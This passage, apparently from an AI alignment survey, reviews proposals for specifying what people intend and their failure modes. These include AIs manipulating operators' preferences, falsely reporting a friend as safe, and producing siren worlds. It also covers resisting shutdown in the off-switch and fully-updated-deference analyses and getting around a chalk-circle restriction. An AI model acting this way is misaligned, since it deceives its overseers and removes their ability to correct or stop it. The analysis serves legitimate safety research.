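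Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For any given level of value, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level. (Mathematically, the set of possible states with at least that much value is compact.) If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, optimising the incomplete target eventually brings total value below the given level, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

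Designers who define an intention target by what people think to mention could still leave out things people care about, even though people's intentions cover them. People seldom mention what they take for granted, such as clean air when they ask for a cheaper power station. However, the theorem relies on a model in which every gain uses up resources, so once these are fully in use, more of one attribute always means less of another. Real policies sometimes improve several things at once, and the theorem would be less alarming for an AI whose best plans were mostly of that kind.

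Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove two results that are more hopeful. Value no longer falls if the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant and the target values the other attributes correctly. People can also keep making gains if they regularly replace the target with one that covers what they currently care about most, as long as the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast they react, and lets them replace the target. Combining the two methods can lead to the best possible state.

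In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth doubts that these remedies help much in practice. People use incomplete targets because some of the things they value are hard or impossible to measure. To choose the right new target at each stage, they would have to measure those things and know how much each one matters at that moment.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition is too weak to show that optimisation will make things worse than they are now, because the theorem requires very low minimum levels and the real ones may not be low enough. The condition is also too strong, because it can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, and an incomplete target can clearly do harm in such a world.

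His own example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y. Total value is x + y, neither can fall below zero, and resources allow any combination with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An AI that maximises only happiness produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world starts with 3 units of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, so people are better off with this AI than without it.

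Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every state that is best overall, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. When it holds, optimising the incomplete target misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and any world in which it fell to its minimum would be worse than today's. When it holds, optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. In Neth's example, Actual Balance holds for a world that starts at 3 and 3 but fails for one that starts at 2 and 2.

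Actual Balance seems the more useful condition for designers, because they only have to judge which worlds are better than the present one. They can ask whether their definition of the intention leaves out anything that people already have and could not bear to lose, perhaps privacy or the freedom to change one's mind. But the harm would come only in the long run, and Neth's results do not show how long that is.

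Pursuing an imperfect target is sometimes the best policy available. In Neth's example, the gap between the best outcome and the one the happiness-maximising AI reaches is about 2.4. If finding out what people truly value would lose them more than that, they do better to let the AI maximise happiness alone when the world starts at 2 and 2, but to leave things as they are when it starts at 3 and 3.

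### Whether anyone can test the extreme version

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson state the most alarming form of the argument, that "virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme ..." They call this the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law and take no position on whether it is true. It is "weak" because it concerns only the limit of extreme optimisation and doesn't estimate how much optimisation would be dangerous or whether any AI could achieve it.

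Kovarik and colleagues start from a common argument for the claim. People's attempts to specify their values, whether directly or indirectly, will be imperfect. An AI with a slightly wrong goal will have reasons to take the world apart, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Humans depend on that world, so they would not survive if this went far enough. A sufficiently powerful agent will get around restrictions. Kovarik and colleagues illustrate this last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot without those orders, or damage its own cameras so that it can't see the chalk.

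They then ask what a formal model would need to test this argument. Concepts such as "human" and "harm" could not be basic elements of the model, because the difficulty of defining them is part of the argument, so a model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" would be useless. The AI would have to be able to dismantle nearly everything in the model, and some outcomes would have to represent human extinction. The model would also need at least one way around restrictions, such as other agents to recruit or physical barriers that the AI could break. Finally, the model would have to be an attempt to represent reality, and experts would have to be able to work out nearly optimal strategies and prove that they were nearly optimal.

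By this standard, the mathematical results so far provide little evidence about extinction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell represent community well-being by a single number, which assumes that the problem of defining it is already solved. Their theorem is evidence about incomplete targets, but it can't show that every possible target is fatally incomplete.

Each requirement makes a model more complicated, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all of them would be too complicated to analyse rigorously. A direct experiment would require building the kind of AI whose danger is in question. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk even if it is real. They suggest that researchers could still divide the argument into parts and study each with a manageable model.

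Kovarik and colleagues return to the idea of making "what we intended" the target when they discuss iterative methods, in which people keep correcting an AI's goal instead of setting it once. Researchers often suggest this approach, but Kovarik and colleagues point out that the AI can end up optimising the correction process itself. If people keep rewarding an AI for behaviour they approve of, it may in effect be maximising their approval over the long term.

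## How a target built on human intentions can be gamed

An AI scored on the number of pink cars has to make or alter cars to raise its score. If the score depends on what its operators want, the AI can also raise it by influencing the operators, since they are part of the world it acts in. It can change their wishes, control what they see, or affect how they would reason if they thought for longer.

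### Changing what people want

Soares describes how this could happen in his sketch of a "do what I mean" system. If the AI understands that its actions affect the operator whose preferences set its ratings, it may give high ratings to actions that make those preferences easier to satisfy.

Suppose the car's owner wants a particular pink, and the AI has a 90% chance of matching it. The AI could instead spend ten minutes persuading her that the car's current grey is more dignified, with a 97% chance of success. If its score is the probability that she ends the day with the car she wants, it will persuade her to keep the grey rather than paint the car.

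Designers can't simply forbid the AI to influence its owner. Soares notes that every question the AI asks to resolve an ambiguity affects the operator in some way. An owner who had never thought about the finish may form a preference as soon as the AI asks whether she wants matt or gloss. A complete ban on influence would therefore stop the AI from asking anything, and a partial ban would require designers to define acceptable influence.

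*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes how an AI that learns its values from people's answers could get the answers it prefers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or use ambiguous words or leading questions. People also react differently to diverting a train with a lever so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of the train, although the two cases are formally similar. An AI expected to generalise from simple examples could present whichever case leads to the principle it wants. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and answer its own questions. A rule against lying would not prevent the milder methods, because they don't require false statements.

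### A learner with no reason to steer

Armstrong traces the problem to a conflict between the values an AI has now and the values it is going to learn. His example is named after Eddie Izzard's "Cake or Death" sketch. In the example, an AI thinks baking cakes and killing people are equally likely to be the right thing to do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask its programmers which is right before it acts. Each cake is worth 1 if cakes are right, and each death is worth 1 if deaths are right.

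If the AI doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The value of asking depends on how the AI judges what it will do after hearing the answer. By its present, divided values, a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth 1 on average and the AI avoids the question. If it judges each later action by the values it will hold at that point, asking is worth

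0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

and it asks. An AI that judges its future by its present values will tend to resist correction, so designers should make it use its future values.

But this gives the AI a reason to choose which values it will have. Suppose it has worked out that the programmers will say "cake". Asking is now worth only 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because its values stay divided until it hears the answer. So it doesn't ask, and it kills three people. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would be worth 3, and the AI would give up as much as 1.5 to get somebody to say "cake".

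Armstrong proposes a condition that removes this incentive, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Let C(u) be the claim that u is the correct set of values. For every u and every action a, the AI must satisfy

E[P(C(u)) after a] = P(C(u)) now

The AI can still learn a lot, but it can't expect any action to shift its values in a predictable direction. Good reasoners follow the same rule about facts. Someone who is certain that tomorrow's evidence will convince her should be convinced today. An AI that knows the answer will be "cake" must therefore value cake already, so it gains nothing by not asking.

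This condition still has a gap. Suppose the AI will learn before it acts which option it can produce three of, and a reliable source is about to tell it that the right option is the harder one. Cake and death remain equally probable, so the condition holds. Yet the AI expects 1.5 if it avoids the source and 1 if it listens. Armstrong therefore strengthens the rule so that it holds given any fact h:

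E[P(C(u) | h) after a] = P(C(u) | h) now

He does not know how to build an AI that meets this condition, and he suspects that it may be too strict to be useful. Much depends on which moment's intentions count. If the correct values are whatever the operators say at the end, the AI can change them by talking to the operators, and the condition fails. But no conversation can change what the operators wanted at noon on the day before the AI was switched on. If that is the target, their answers are only evidence about it, and an AI that asked a leading question would know that the answer was weaker evidence. Davis's panel of admirable dead people has the same advantage. The drawback is that the target stays the same even if people later change their minds for good reasons.

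Armstrong's other proposal lets the values change and compensates the AI for the difference. Suppose the AI maximises u and receives an authorised instruction to maximise v instead. Apart from constants left over from earlier changes, its score becomes

v − E(v if it switches) + E(u if it does not switch)

Suppose an AI expects 10 points from painting cars pink and 4 from painting them blue. If it is told to switch to blue, it receives an extra 6 points to make up the difference. It expects 10 points either way, so it has no reason to block the instruction or to provoke it. Armstrong proves that such an AI acts purely on its original goal, u, before the switch and purely on its new goal, v, afterwards.

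Indifference has its own drawbacks. The AI has no reason to seek out its operators' views or to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and it could build other agents that lack the mechanism. It would also sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now. Designers could add a desire to learn, but this would upset the balance, although Armstrong thinks they could calculate by how much. They must also specify which changes count as authorised, since the AI should resist the others, and so they must again decide whether the owner who was talked into grey has really changed her mind.

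### Satisfying the inspection instead of the wish

An AI can exploit the way people check its work without changing what they want. Soares imagines an operator whose friend must go into hiding. The AI can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon him somewhere dangerous and use the resources it saves to improve the operator's life. In both cases, it reports that he is safe. If the operator trusts the report, she prefers what she sees in the second case, though she would be horrified to learn the truth. Her preferences are about what happens to her friend, so an AI can't capture them by looking only at what she observes.

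One remedy is to let people examine the whole outcome before they approve it. Armstrong had earlier tested this idea with a thought experiment in which people allow an evil superintelligence only to design possible future worlds and present them for inspection, each with a plan for bringing it about. The AI must do this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds. The inspectors use all their values, statistics and trick questions, but their inspection is far simpler than an entire future. The AI can therefore design a "siren world", which looks irresistible but hides enormous suffering where nobody will look. Such a world might seem strange at first, then appear to teach the inspectors what they had always valued, so that they come to see each doubt as further confirmation.

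The argument doesn't need the evil AI. If it could design such a world, that world is possible, and an unrestricted search for the best-looking future could find it. The search could also find "marketing worlds", which have no hidden horror but in which everything serves to impress the inspector. A world of happy people who live as they like will probably look less impressive than a world of puppets that can be made to display whatever the inspector is looking for. Extra checks don't remove the problem. If a world must pass a statistical summary, an automated test and a human visit, the search will favour worlds that are good at passing all three.

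Armstrong's remedy was to search less widely. He supposed that one random world in 10^100 is acceptable and one in 10^120 is a trap, meaning a siren or marketing world. The searcher draws a number of worlds at random and picks the one that looks best, which will be a trap if the draw contains one.

| Worlds searched | Chance of at least one acceptable world | Chance of at least one trap |
|---|---|---|
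| 10^99 | 9.5% | 1 in 10^21 |
| 10^100 | 63% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 10^102 | almost 100% | 1 in 10^18 |
| 10^119 | almost 100% | 9.5% |
| 10^121 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

A search of 10^99 worlds is safe but will probably not find an acceptable world. Armstrong suggested searching 10^101 or 10^102, which makes finding an acceptable world almost certain and finding a trap almost impossible. Searching more worlds may lead to better ones, but it also raises the risk of a trap, and by 10^120 the search will probably end in a trap.

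The frequencies are invented, and the safe range depends on them. If one world in 10^101 were a trap, a search wide enough to have a 95% chance of finding an acceptable world would also have about a 26% chance of including a trap.

A reader objected that a smaller search doesn't change the proportions, since there are still 10^20 acceptable worlds for every trap. This is true, but it would settle the matter only if the AI chose at random among the worlds that pass. When it takes the best-looking one, a single trap is enough. Another reader suggested taking the first world that passes inspection, which keeps the chance of a trap at about one in 10^20 however long the search lasts. Armstrong agreed that this was better than his own version. (It is a form of satisficing, which has problems of its own.)

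A more serious objection is that the best-looking world could still be good even if it isn't the best. Even if looks were unrelated to quality among the worlds that pass, the best-looking one would on average be as good as the others. A defender of the argument replied that as worlds improve, further real improvements become harder to find, while human biases stay as easy to exploit. He conceded that the winner could still be very good. The objection weakens the case against marketing worlds, since some of them may be pleasant enough. It does less to weaken the case against siren worlds, which by definition combine a high score with great suffering.

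Armstrong also proposed limiting the search to realistic futures. If people face 25 yes-or-no decisions, there are 2^25, or about 34 million, possible futures. That is too few to contain a trap by chance, and because people chose decisions they think important, the set is much more likely than a random one to include something acceptable. No option may involve switching on an AI that itself tries to pass the inspection. A reader noticed that realistic futures also come about through people acting on human values, so some of the safety comes from those values rather than from the small number of options.

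### Arguments that persuade without being valid

If the operators don't know what they want, the AI has to work out what they would want after reflection. Soares suggests that it could extrapolate its model of an operator towards what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles fit together with her judgments about particular cases. Simulating years of thought would take a lot of computation. A method that needs less is to search for moral arguments that would bring her to a stable view she would approve of in retrospect.

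That search could find arguments that wrongly pass the test by causing a religious conversion or a psychotic breakdown, since a convert usually approves of having converted. Designers could tell the AI to use only valid arguments, but then they would have to define a valid moral argument, which is much of what they hoped the AI would work out. People also find it hard to predict what will persuade them, so they can't list the dangerous arguments in advance.

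The AI could show each argument to the operators and ask whether it is valid. In everyday life this works fairly well, because an argument that convinces intelligent sceptics is often valid. But a superintelligent search for persuasive arguments may find one that is invalid and almost impossible to resist. Soares points out that an operator who has just been persuaded by such an argument will call it valid, so her answer is not a reliable label.

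Suppose an operator labels 1,000 arguments as valid or invalid and gets ten wrong. If the mistakes are scattered at random, an AI trained on her labels will probably still learn roughly what she means by a valid argument. If she mislabels the ten most persuasive arguments, the AI learns to accept as valid the kind of argument that its search will favour. Her accuracy is 99% in both cases, so measuring only her accuracy would not reveal the difference.

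Soares sees the same problem in asking a superintelligence for help with philosophy. People might request a paper on consciousness that makes a reader feel she has fully understood the subject. A wide search for a paper that produces that feeling may not find a correct one.

Even honest arguments may leave the target unclear. Christiano has suggested that people's preferences about their own preferences could depend on the path their reflection takes. An operator might settle on one view after hearing arguments in one order and on another after hearing the same arguments in reverse. There would then be no single answer to what she would want on reflection, and an AI that chose the order would choose the result.

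### Christiano's formal definition

Christiano's 2012 proposal does not need an AI to search for persuasive arguments. It defines the goal as whatever a person would decide after a long deliberation of her own, which never has to take place. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Researchers record detailed data about a person's brain and behaviour.
2. A mathematical rule uses the data to pick out a model of her, giving more weight to simpler programs that reproduce the recordings.
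3. The definition places this model in a virtual environment with enormous computing power and as much time as she needs to think.
4. When she has finished, she enters a formal goal at a virtual terminal. This goal is called U in Christiano's proposal, but in this report's terms it is the target, T.
5. The AI takes the action with the highest expected score on that goal, given whatever it can work out about what she would enter.

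*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the outcome of the deliberation to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define and very hard to compute. Mathematicians can approximate that number without counting the primes, and the hope is that a capable AI could likewise estimate the outcome without running the deliberation.

The method can also postpone other philosophical questions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the author would judge it to be after idealised reflection. An AI should take the action with the highest expected value, but decision theorists disagree about how to work out what would happen if it took a given action. The essay argues that people can leave this question to the AI too. Christiano wanted to leave such work until later because he thought humanity faced a threat of catastrophe now, and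 people with more time could do the philosophy.

One critic replied that the outcome of the deliberation can't be what we mean by human values, because we can already describe ways for the deliberation to fail. For instance, the virtual environment might gradually distort the person's judgment. But Christiano claimed only that his goal was "not terrible", which could be true even if it defines human values imperfectly.

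The model of the person may also be wrong. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* cites the statistician George Box's warning that all models are wrong. An error too small to matter in a minute's conversation could grow over centuries of simulated thought. Soares also raises the ethical worry that a sufficiently accurate simulation of a person might be sentient. The definition doesn't require anyone to run the simulation, but an AI might run something close to it to improve its estimate.

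The virtual environment also allows a very hard search inside the definition. Someone with almost unlimited computing power could examine every possible future and choose the one that looks best, a possibility that inspired the idea of siren worlds. She could also reason about other powerful agents in enough detail to receive threats from them. *An argument against indirect normativity*, a forum post, reports an objection that its author had discussed with Christiano, who agreed that it was serious. The post omits the details because the forum restricted discussion of the subject, but the replies suggest that the objection concerns blackmail. In one reply, Yudkowsky wrote that blackmail could let a remote attacker take over many kinds of AI, with or without indirect goals, and that nobody yet knew how to describe an immune design.

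Another reply in defence of the proposal was that the person in the virtual environment can notice any problem people can notice today, and can refuse to bargain until she understands the risks. This seems a good answer to dangers that arise during the deliberation, provided she recognises them in time. It doesn't help if the rule in step 2 picks out the wrong program, because then she isn't the one deliberating.

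### Capture through the simplicity rule

Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, had already described how such a rule, which halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, can go wrong. If the universe follows simple laws, the shortest program that reproduces the recordings may simulate the whole universe and then point to the person. That program wouldn't give researchers a separate model of her that they could move to a virtual room.

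A worse possibility is that agents with far greater resources are simulating her. Suppose that a program describing our universe and the person's place in it takes 1,500 bits. A program describing the simulators' universe and the place where they write their results takes 1,480. Both reproduce every recording, but the second has

2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

times the weight. The simulators could match her behaviour perfectly until the definition asks for a goal, and then supply one of their own. The AI would correctly conclude that its target is whatever they wrote. More recordings would not expose them, since they can reproduce those as well.

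The numbers are made up, and nobody knows whether such simulators exist or how much weight they would receive. Still, a definition meant to express one person's considered wishes should not depend on the answer. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* proposes a field called "metacosmology" to study such questions. Researchers would ask which simple laws produce intelligent life, what the resulting minds would want and how many resources they would control, then use the answers to estimate the probability of specific simulation hypotheses. These estimates could help designers judge how serious the danger of capture is, but would not remove it.

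About ten years after Christiano's proposal, Tamsin Leake suggested a different way to locate the person, called the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI). Someone receives a computer file containing a long, distinctive string of data and has a fixed interval, perhaps a day, to write an answer in a second file. This happens once in reality. The formal definition uses simple descriptions of the world that contain both files to specify what the second file would have contained if the first had held a different question. An answer can include a question for the next round, so a long chain of hypothetical days can form a deliberation that ends in a formal goal.

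QACI needs no separate model of a brain. Programs that simulate the whole universe were a nuisance for the 2012 definition, but QACI is designed to find one. The person also spends each round in her own office rather than centuries in a virtual room. However, she can pass her mistakes on to the next round, and a simulation run by someone who had copied both files would fit the data as well as the real world does. Anyone relying on QACI therefore still needs a reason to expect that the simplest matching description is the real one.

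Neither definition is close to practical use. Christiano has agreed that no known technique could make an AI pursue a goal defined so abstractly. When a reader asked why a later version differed from the 2012 version, he said that an AI able to acquire power might still be unable to reason about the original definition. Such an AI would have to act on a poor estimate of what the person would have decided, and the result would depend heavily on how it handled its uncertainty.

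## The proposal to keep the AI uncertain about what was intended

Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed an AI that aims to give people what they want but starts out uncertain what that is. It treats what people say and do, including their instructions, as evidence of what they want. Such an AI has a reason to ask questions, to let people overrule it, and to avoid extreme plans that would be disastrous if its guess were wrong.

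### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described this relationship as a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on θ, one or more numbers representing what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot learns to satisfy the human's desires rather than adopt them as its own, so if it notices that she wants coffee in the morning, it learns to bring her coffee.

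In one of their examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she likes staples slightly more. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and one of each only 1. But if she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she likes both about equally, so it makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth 45.9. This gains her 4.1 from the robot's items, for a loss of 0.02 on her own.

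The robot stays cautious only while it can still learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that once learning ends, its best policy is to maximise the reward under the average θ in its beliefs. It then optimises as hard as a robot with a fixed goal.

Optimal strategies for these games are very hard to compute. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier experiments used small grid worlds with at most about ten possible goals, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. The paper's own environment has about 10^400 possible goals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games that a robot can solve exactly, because the human chooses actions that signal her goal and the robot interprets them that way. This resolves the robot's uncertainty in a single step. They tested the method on a simple block-building task. Faster learning makes an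 assistant more useful, but if the assistant defers because it is uncertain, it also sooner loses its reason to defer.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot has an action in mind. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. The robot's options are then worth:

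Act: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch off: 0

Defer: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring to the human is best because the human presses the switch exactly when the action is bad. If the switch were triggered at random, the robot would have no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the human always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring, and it does better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad.

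The advantage of deferring disappears once the robot is sure that the action is worth +10. Acting and deferring are then both worth 10, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it thinks she would wrongly stop a good action one time in twenty, deferring is worth only 9.5, so it bypasses her. It does so even if its certainty is mistaken and the action is really worth −20.

The robot may bypass the human even when it isn't completely certain that its action is good. If she makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, the robot bypasses her once its confidence that the action is good exceeds 97.4%. Bypassing the human is sometimes the right policy. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

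Later work specifies more precisely when an AI will defer. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human tells the robot something about her preferences, and the robot uses a learned model to estimate what she wants. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI on models that ignore their own uncertainty. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should. Two are that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what she has observed. The second is hard to meet, since people may want an off switch because they have noticed something the AI has missed.

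Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot's uncertainty to be accurate. They found that a robot with exaggerated doubts defers more readily but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

### Reading an instruction in its context

Inverse reward design is a way to make a robot suitably uncertain about a goal that someone has written down. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to cross lawns and dirt paths. She writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. She doesn't think about lava, so a robot that takes her reward literally may later drive into some.

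Their method treats the reward Alice wrote as evidence about the one she wanted. It assumes that she probably chose a reward that would produce good behaviour in the places she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward earned in those places by a robot following the stated one)

A larger β means a more competent designer. None of the places Alice had in mind contained lava, so she would have been just as likely to write this reward whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot therefore can't infer how she feels about lava from her failure to mention it.

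This uncertainty alone does not make the robot careful. Suppose a shortcut through lava saves 4 points of travel, and the robot thinks crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. The shortcut is worth 4 on average, so a robot that maximises the average takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot judge plans by the worst reward in a sample of plausible ones. By that standard the shortcut is worth −6, so the robot goes around the lava.

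The researchers tested this proposal in a simulated world where lava covered 5% of the test map. The robot reliably avoided the lava when its sensors labelled each type of ground. In another version, two sensors agreed in training, but in the test one of them gave the same reading for lava as for the target. The robot went to a target that both sensors recognised. When it had only 50 unlabelled sensor readings, the robot still avoided lava much of the time. It did worse if Alice's reward depended on a classifier that had to call every square dirt, grass or target.

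The pink film that peels off after a week is similar to the lava. An owner's approval on seeing the car is a sensible test of ordinary paint jobs, but an AI using this method would give that approval little weight when judging a film nobody had considered. To do this, the AI has to recognise that the film is a new kind of case, and its list of possible rewards must include one that values paint that lasts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't be expected to work well unless the robot gives some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward.

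### The problem of fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the action only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* uses this possibility to argue against relying on uncertainty for control.

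Suppose an AI sees its programmers walking towards the off switch and infers that it has been pursuing the wrong objective. Two other objectives remain, and it thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. It would score 100 by pursuing the right one, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 50 by compromising between them. If it shuts down, the programmers will pursue the right objective less efficiently and score 60. Shutting down is therefore better than guessing or compromising, but the AI could score close to 100 by preventing the shutdown, studying the programmers until it knows which objective is right, and then pursuing it. It can choose this plan before it knows which objective is right, because it can foresee that it will find out.

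If the right objective is on the AI's list, this may be good for the programmers too, since they get 100 instead of 60. It is dangerous if the right objective is missing. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI whose possible objectives all involve filling the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to stop it by pointing out that it doesn't know the colour. It asks them, and once they say red, it no longer needs them.

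In a more realistic case, designers define T, the AI's target, by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats human behaviour as evidence about T. When people warn it not to kill the cat, it listens. Later it becomes able to scan a brain completely and works out that T amounts to "what brains maximally want", which is heroin. People shout "stop", but the AI already knows everything about brains that T requires, so shouting gives it no new information about T. The definition was wrong from the beginning. Uncertainty had kept the AI from acting on the error, and learning more removed the uncertainty without correcting the definition.

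Designers might try to make T impossible to learn. Arbital replies that the AI could then learn nothing from people's objections either. Eventually it would decide that it had all the evidence it could get, and it would then maximise the average of the remaining objectives, as the theorem about assistance games also predicts. Designers need an AI that expects its own reasoning about T to go wrong even after accounting for people's objections. Arbital compares this to "Death in Damascus", a puzzle in decision theory in which a nearly perfect predictor tells you that you will die in whichever city you choose. It isn't clear that any solution to that puzzle would help.

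### When the uncertainty itself contains a bug

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming error can have the same effect without a brain scan. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In its example, an AI can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, in which case the AI counts the −50 as +54. The AI is uncertain about what the human wants but does not consider that its program may be faulty.

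A faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it expects a payoff of either 2 or 54. As a result, the human loses 50 one time in twenty, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she can gain in all the other cases. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides for itself whether to obey it.

If the programmers hard-code the shutdown, she can recommend the safe action and order a shutdown when the AI ignores her. She then earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.9. But the AI may find a way to avoid the switch. Carey also tries a simple form of Armstrong's compensation, in which an AI that reaches the switch loses nothing by shutting down. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the AI worse off. It fails if the AI gains even slightly by avoiding the switch, perhaps because the AI can use the switch's parts for something else.

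The theorems about deference assume that the AI's beliefs about the human are correct, apart from the uncertainty it knows it has. Carey points out that people want a shutdown button for the occasions when such assumptions fail. He argues for a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the program contains large errors. He also argues that the AI should have no incentive to remove the module. People's ability to correct the AI would then not depend on what it believes they want.

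### Russell's replies

Russell answered the objection in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published. He said the AI in the paperclip story starts by giving zero probability to nearly everything people might want. In his proposal, the AI starts with a weak prior, which spreads probability widely, and narrows it gradually, so it should never become certain of something false. He said that while the AI is still uncertain, it will choose cautious actions and ask permission.

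Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops exploring when it expects to gain more by acting than by gathering further evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that for any learning rule people now know how to write, the average of the objectives the AI still considers possible at that point will be far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to correct, but if the programmers left one line out of the rule, the AI still wouldn't let them add it.

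Russell's second reply was that the objective need not be exactly right. He argued that if the AI's objective is 0.1% different from the true one, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. This is correct if the 0.1% measures the value people lose when the AI optimises, but it doesn't follow from 99.9% agreement on ordinary cases, since a hard search may end at a case where the two objectives disagree.

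He also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, which the AI should announce like any other. Nobody needs to object if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, and otherwise the AI has a reason to ask first. This works as long as the AI thinks that observing might be bad for people. If observing looks worthwhile under every objective on its list, the AI is like the robot that is sure of its +10, and it will interpret a refusal as a mistake.

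Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence can correct. Defenders of the proposal have called "fully updated deference" a misleading name for this problem. They argue that an AI that reasons well and whose prior includes the true objective will refuse a shutdown only when refusing serves people. One critic reported after a discussion with Russell that he hoped cognitive science could keep pace with AI, so that each generation of systems would have an account of human values good enough for its abilities. That seems a reasonable defense of uncertainty as a temporary measure, but it no longer relies on uncertainty alone to make a bad definition safe.

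Astral Codex Ten reports a practical objection from MIRI that nobody knows how to put this kind of uncertainty into a modern AI. Developers train such systems by rewarding good results, and this procedure has no obvious place for the uncertainty. Russell answered that this is true only of deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with more programmable methods.

### Agents that plan for the worst

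Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that is pessimistic about how the world will respond to its actions, rather than about what an instruction means. The agent considers many models of how the world works, including how its actions lead to rewards. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a fixed level β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case across them.

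Suppose ordinary paint earns 0.7 in every model, and the agent has four models of what the peeling film would earn:

| Model | Probability | Reward for the film |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 |
| B | 30% | 0.8 |
| C | 8% | 0.1 |
| D | 2% | 0 |

The film earns about 0.79 on average, so an agent that maximises the average uses it. A pessimistic agent with β at 85% also uses the film, because it considers only A and B, under which the film earns at least 0.8. With β at 95%, the agent must also consider C, under which the film earns only 0.1, so the agent chooses paint.

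The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human or a policy already known to be safe. It tends to do so when the mentor seems likely to get much more reward than the agent would in its own worst case. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They also prove that if β is high enough, the agent will very probably never cause an event of a given kind unless the mentor has already caused one.

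This guarantee could prevent a disaster that the designers forgot to mention when they defined T, because they don't need to list the events they fear. It doesn't cover harm that has happened before, and the agent would be as reluctant to cause an unprecedented good event as a bad one. The guarantee also requires the true world to be among the models the agent considers, and the full calculation is intractable.

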